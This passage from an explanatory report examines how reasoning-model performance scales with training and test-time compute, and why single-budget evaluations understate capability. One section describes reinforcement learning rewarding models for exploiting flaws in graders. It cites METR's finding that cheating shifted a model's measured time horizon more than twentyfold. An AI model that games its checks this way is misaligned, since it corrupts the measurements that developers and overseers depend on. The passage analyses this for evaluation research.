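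Some recipes don't follow the curve for long. Khatri and colleagues' starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of attempts were being cut off for reaching the length limit. Their curves are useful for comparing stable recipes, but a developer may have to run a recipe for some time to find out whether it is stable.

### When the curve bends

A forecaster who sees only the rising part of an S-curve can't tell where it will level off. For this reason, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a straight line instead, plotted against the logarithm of compute. The line approximates the S-curve over a short range. With B = 1.7, a line that matches the curve's height and slope at C_mid gives 79% of the possible gain at twice C_mid, close to the curve's 76%. At four times C_mid, the line gives 109% and the curve gives 91%.

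Cheng and colleagues compared the straight line and the S-curve on two training runs of their Qwen model. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, where the two were often nearly indistinguishable, and continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The run on mathematics and programming levelled off, as expected from the S-curve. Forecasts were reliable on mathematics benchmarks, but less so on programming and planning, where scores fluctuated more during training.

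Part of the final score can be predicted before reinforcement learning starts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* compares scores after reinforcement learning with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Models with a lower loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99. The correlation was strongest after the most reinforcement learning. But the study had enough data to estimate a ceiling on the score only for models with 20 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

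*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) applies a harder test to reinforcement learning in general, checking forecasts at 10 to 100 times the compute used to fit them. It argues that no such scaling laws exist for arbitrary environments. Unlike in ordinary language-model training, a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, so its training data change as it improves. The successful forecasts by Khatri and colleagues may therefore depend on a stable training recipe and a large, uniform set of problems with dependable answers.

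### The cost of gains bought with test-time compute

A forecast that more compute will raise a score doesn't show whether anyone will pay for that compute. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that gains from test-time compute are costly to sustain, because a developer pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. If an improvement costs $100 million in training and the model then answers 10 billion questions, the training adds one cent to the cost of each answer. If the same improvement instead comes from reasoning that costs 10 cents more per answer, those 10 billion answers cost an extra $1 billion, and the total keeps growing with use.

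The burden may not last. METR cites a 2025 analysis in which Epoch AI found that the price of running language models had fallen rapidly, though at different rates for different tasks. If the price for a given level of performance halved every year, those 10 cents would fall to about one cent in a little over three years. Ord's argument would still apply to the newest capabilities. METR also cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that a fixed level of performance gets much cheaper over time, while the best available performance keeps requiring more spending. A capability that first appears at a very high budget may therefore take some years to become cheap enough for everyday use.

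Failed attempts also add to the cost of each success. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 5% of the time, each success costs $40 on average, provided that someone can recognise it. A person who reliably does the task for $30 is then cheaper, even though the model would eventually succeed.

### Why one score at one budget understates a model

METR considers a single score sufficient if performance barely changes as the budget grows. If performance is still rising, the score depends on the budget the evaluator chose. AISI measures performance with an 80% time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model has an 80% chance of completing. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the current frontier's horizon on a set of cybersecurity tasks is roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and roughly 14 hours with 50 million.

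As the token budget shrinks, models fail the longest tasks first, because those tasks need the most tokens. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model.

The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models from the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every eight months on the shallower trend, they would double every five months on the steeper one. But the trend predicts results on individual tasks poorly, since newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

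Many of these results come from experiments in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). On five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, six models had 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the text grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced earlier parts with a summary to continue. It could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition, the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

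Repeated submissions improved results on every benchmark. Telling the model whether it was right helped most on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. This feedback makes the results better than many users would get, because a run succeeds as soon as any submission is correct, so the score resembles coverage. All the cybersecurity results include this feedback, though an agent looking for a hidden piece of text can often tell without it when it has found the text.

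In his 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown argues that single-number benchmarks obscure both what models can do and trends that matter for safety. He proposes plotting performance against compute. He also wants developers to account for realistic high-compute use in their preparedness frameworks, the documents that set out which capabilities call for extra safeguards.

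Following this advice can take many tokens. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 short cybersecurity tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, could take up to 17.75 billion tokens for one model, more than twice what GenCluster used to write all its olympiad programs. A low limit can also be useful for comparing models. METR quotes AISI as saying that, without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons.

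Performance doesn't keep improving indefinitely as test-time compute increases. The plateaus that MIRI found are compatible with AISI's results if newer models level off at larger budgets. AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget by checking when extra compute stops enabling a model to solve harder tasks. An evaluator could then distinguish a model that lacks a capability from one that ran out of tokens.

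Tillman argues that compute extrapolation, improvement beyond the budgets used in training, makes it much harder to evaluate dangerous capabilities. If a model couldn't benefit from more compute per task than it had in training, an evaluator could find its best performance by testing it up to that budget. But if the model keeps improving past that budget, someone who uses ten times as much compute as the evaluator may get results that no test has shown.

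### Reading a pipeline and observing a strategy

Anyone who reads the code of a hand-designed pipeline can predict much of what it will do. Before a contest, a reader of o1-ioi's scaffold would know that it would generate test inputs, cluster programs by their outputs and submit no more than 50 per problem, though not which programs the model would write. An engineer could stop the clustering by deleting that step from the code.

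o3 learned its habit of comparing a fast program with a slow one, so there is no code to read that specifies when it will do this. To find out how often it does, and on which problems, someone has to run it and look. The habit may also appear in ordinary software work where nobody asked for a second program, or be missing from a contest problem where it would help. Observation can also miss rare behaviour. A model's written chain of thought can give some warning of what it is about to do, but its actions don't always depend on what it has written.

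Cheng and colleagues measured how reinforcement learning changes a model's choice of method. They sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions from their Qwen model, before and after training it on mathematics, and used a language model to group the responses by method. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three methods, while the trained model used a single method, based on binary search, in all 16 responses. The trained model's method on a question is therefore easier to predict from its earlier responses to that question.

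The method a trained model will use is harder to predict from the base model alone. About 13% of the trained model's responses used a method that was missing from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On another programming question, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search. Some of these methods may just have been too rare before training to appear in 16 responses.

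Cheng and colleagues use a simplified model to explain such shifts. The model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. They prove that, if the penalty for drifting from the starting model is very small, training keeps only the strategies with the most support from similar training problems. These strategies stay in their original proportions to one another.

Suppose the base model would use brute force on a new problem 50% of the time, binary search 30% and a formula 20%. If training on similar problems rewarded brute force and binary search equally and never rewarded the formula, the trained model would use brute force 62.5% of the time, binary search 37.5% and the formula never. It would do better than the base model if the new problem required binary search, but would always fail if it required the formula.

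This prediction requires knowing which methods training rewarded, which of them the base model was most likely to use, and which the new problem requires. The theory also assumes a fixed list of strategies and a fixed measure of how similar two problems are, but a real model's measure of similarity is hidden in its weights and may change during training. In the experiments, training on the same mathematics problems changed Qwen's and Gemma's performance in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics, so the training data alone were not enough to predict the effect.

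### The same reward can favour testing and cheating

Reinforcement learning favours whatever passes the check, which can encourage a model to test its programs but also to exploit flaws in the grader. If a rollout passes only because of a gap in the tests, GRPO reinforces it as much as a sound solution in the same group.

A single lucky pass has little effect over many groups, but a habit of exploiting flaws in the check can spread if it passes more often than honest work. Suppose honest attempts at a hard problem pass 5% of the time and attempts that exploit a flaw pass 80% of the time. Exploitation then earns the reward 16 times as often. It has no advantage on an easy problem that honest attempts solve 90% of the time. If this argument is right, exploitation should be most common where problems are hard and checks are weak.

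DeepSeek-AI avoided trained scorers for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks, and developers can also improve the tests and penalise known forms of cheating. But an exploit that nobody has detected still gets the same reward as a solution.

METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how much cheating can affect a measurement. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The higher figure includes tasks the model didn't complete as intended. The lower one may understate what the model can do, because it might have been able to complete some of those tasks honestly. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, so predicting a model's score can require predicting whether it will cheat. A score that rises with compute may mean that the model solves more problems, finds more flaws in the grader, or both.

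### Which learned behaviours are foreseeable?

Developers can foresee some kinds of behaviour from the reward used in training, even if they can't predict the exact strategy a model will learn. Many developers train models with automatic checks and length limits, which put similar pressures on each model. A hidden test suite rewards finding bugs before submitting, a length limit penalises attempts that never reach an answer, and a flawed check rewards exploiting the flaw.

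How much can be predicted depends on how many methods earn the reward. If only one method works, and the model sometimes uses it, training will probably make it common. If several work, which one spreads depends partly on the model's habits before training. In the Countdown experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, Qwen and Llama learned different habits from the same reward. Someone could have predicted this difference by sampling both models before training, but not from the reward alone.

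For contest programming, one could therefore reasonably have predicted that a model with a code interpreter would learn to test its programs. It would have been much harder to predict that o3 would do so by writing a brute-force solution, because the model could also have worked through small examples by hand or checked the output for properties that every correct answer must have. Similarly, a developer who finds a gap in a grader before training can expect some model to exploit it, but may miss other gaps.

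### Are mistakes less consistent after longer reasoning?

A model's mistakes are easier to anticipate if it makes the same ones every time. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from January 2026, divides a model's error into bias, the part that stays the same across repeated runs, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. It defines incoherence as

incoherence = variance / total error

For numerical answers, the total error is the square of the bias plus the variance, and incoherence is the share of that error that comes from variance. If the right answer is 100 and a model always answers 110, its squared bias is 100, its variance is 0 and its incoherence is 0. If it answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half, its average answer is right, its variance is 100 and its incoherence is 1. The paper reports that incoherence rises the longer models reason and act.

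If this is right, averaging or voting over repeated samples should be more useful after long reasoning, because it can cancel mistakes that vary.

Incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the total error falls and the variance stays the same. If the squared bias falls from 90 to 10 and the variance stays at 10, the total error falls from 100 to 20, but incoherence rises from 10% to 50%. Length can also mislead, as it can in studies of accuracy. If a model reasons for longer when it is uncertain, its long attempts will vary more even if the extra reasoning didn't cause the variation.

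Inconsistent results also don't rule out a consistent aim. If a model tried to exploit a grader on every run and succeeded on half, its scores would be highly variable, but its aim would be easy to predict.
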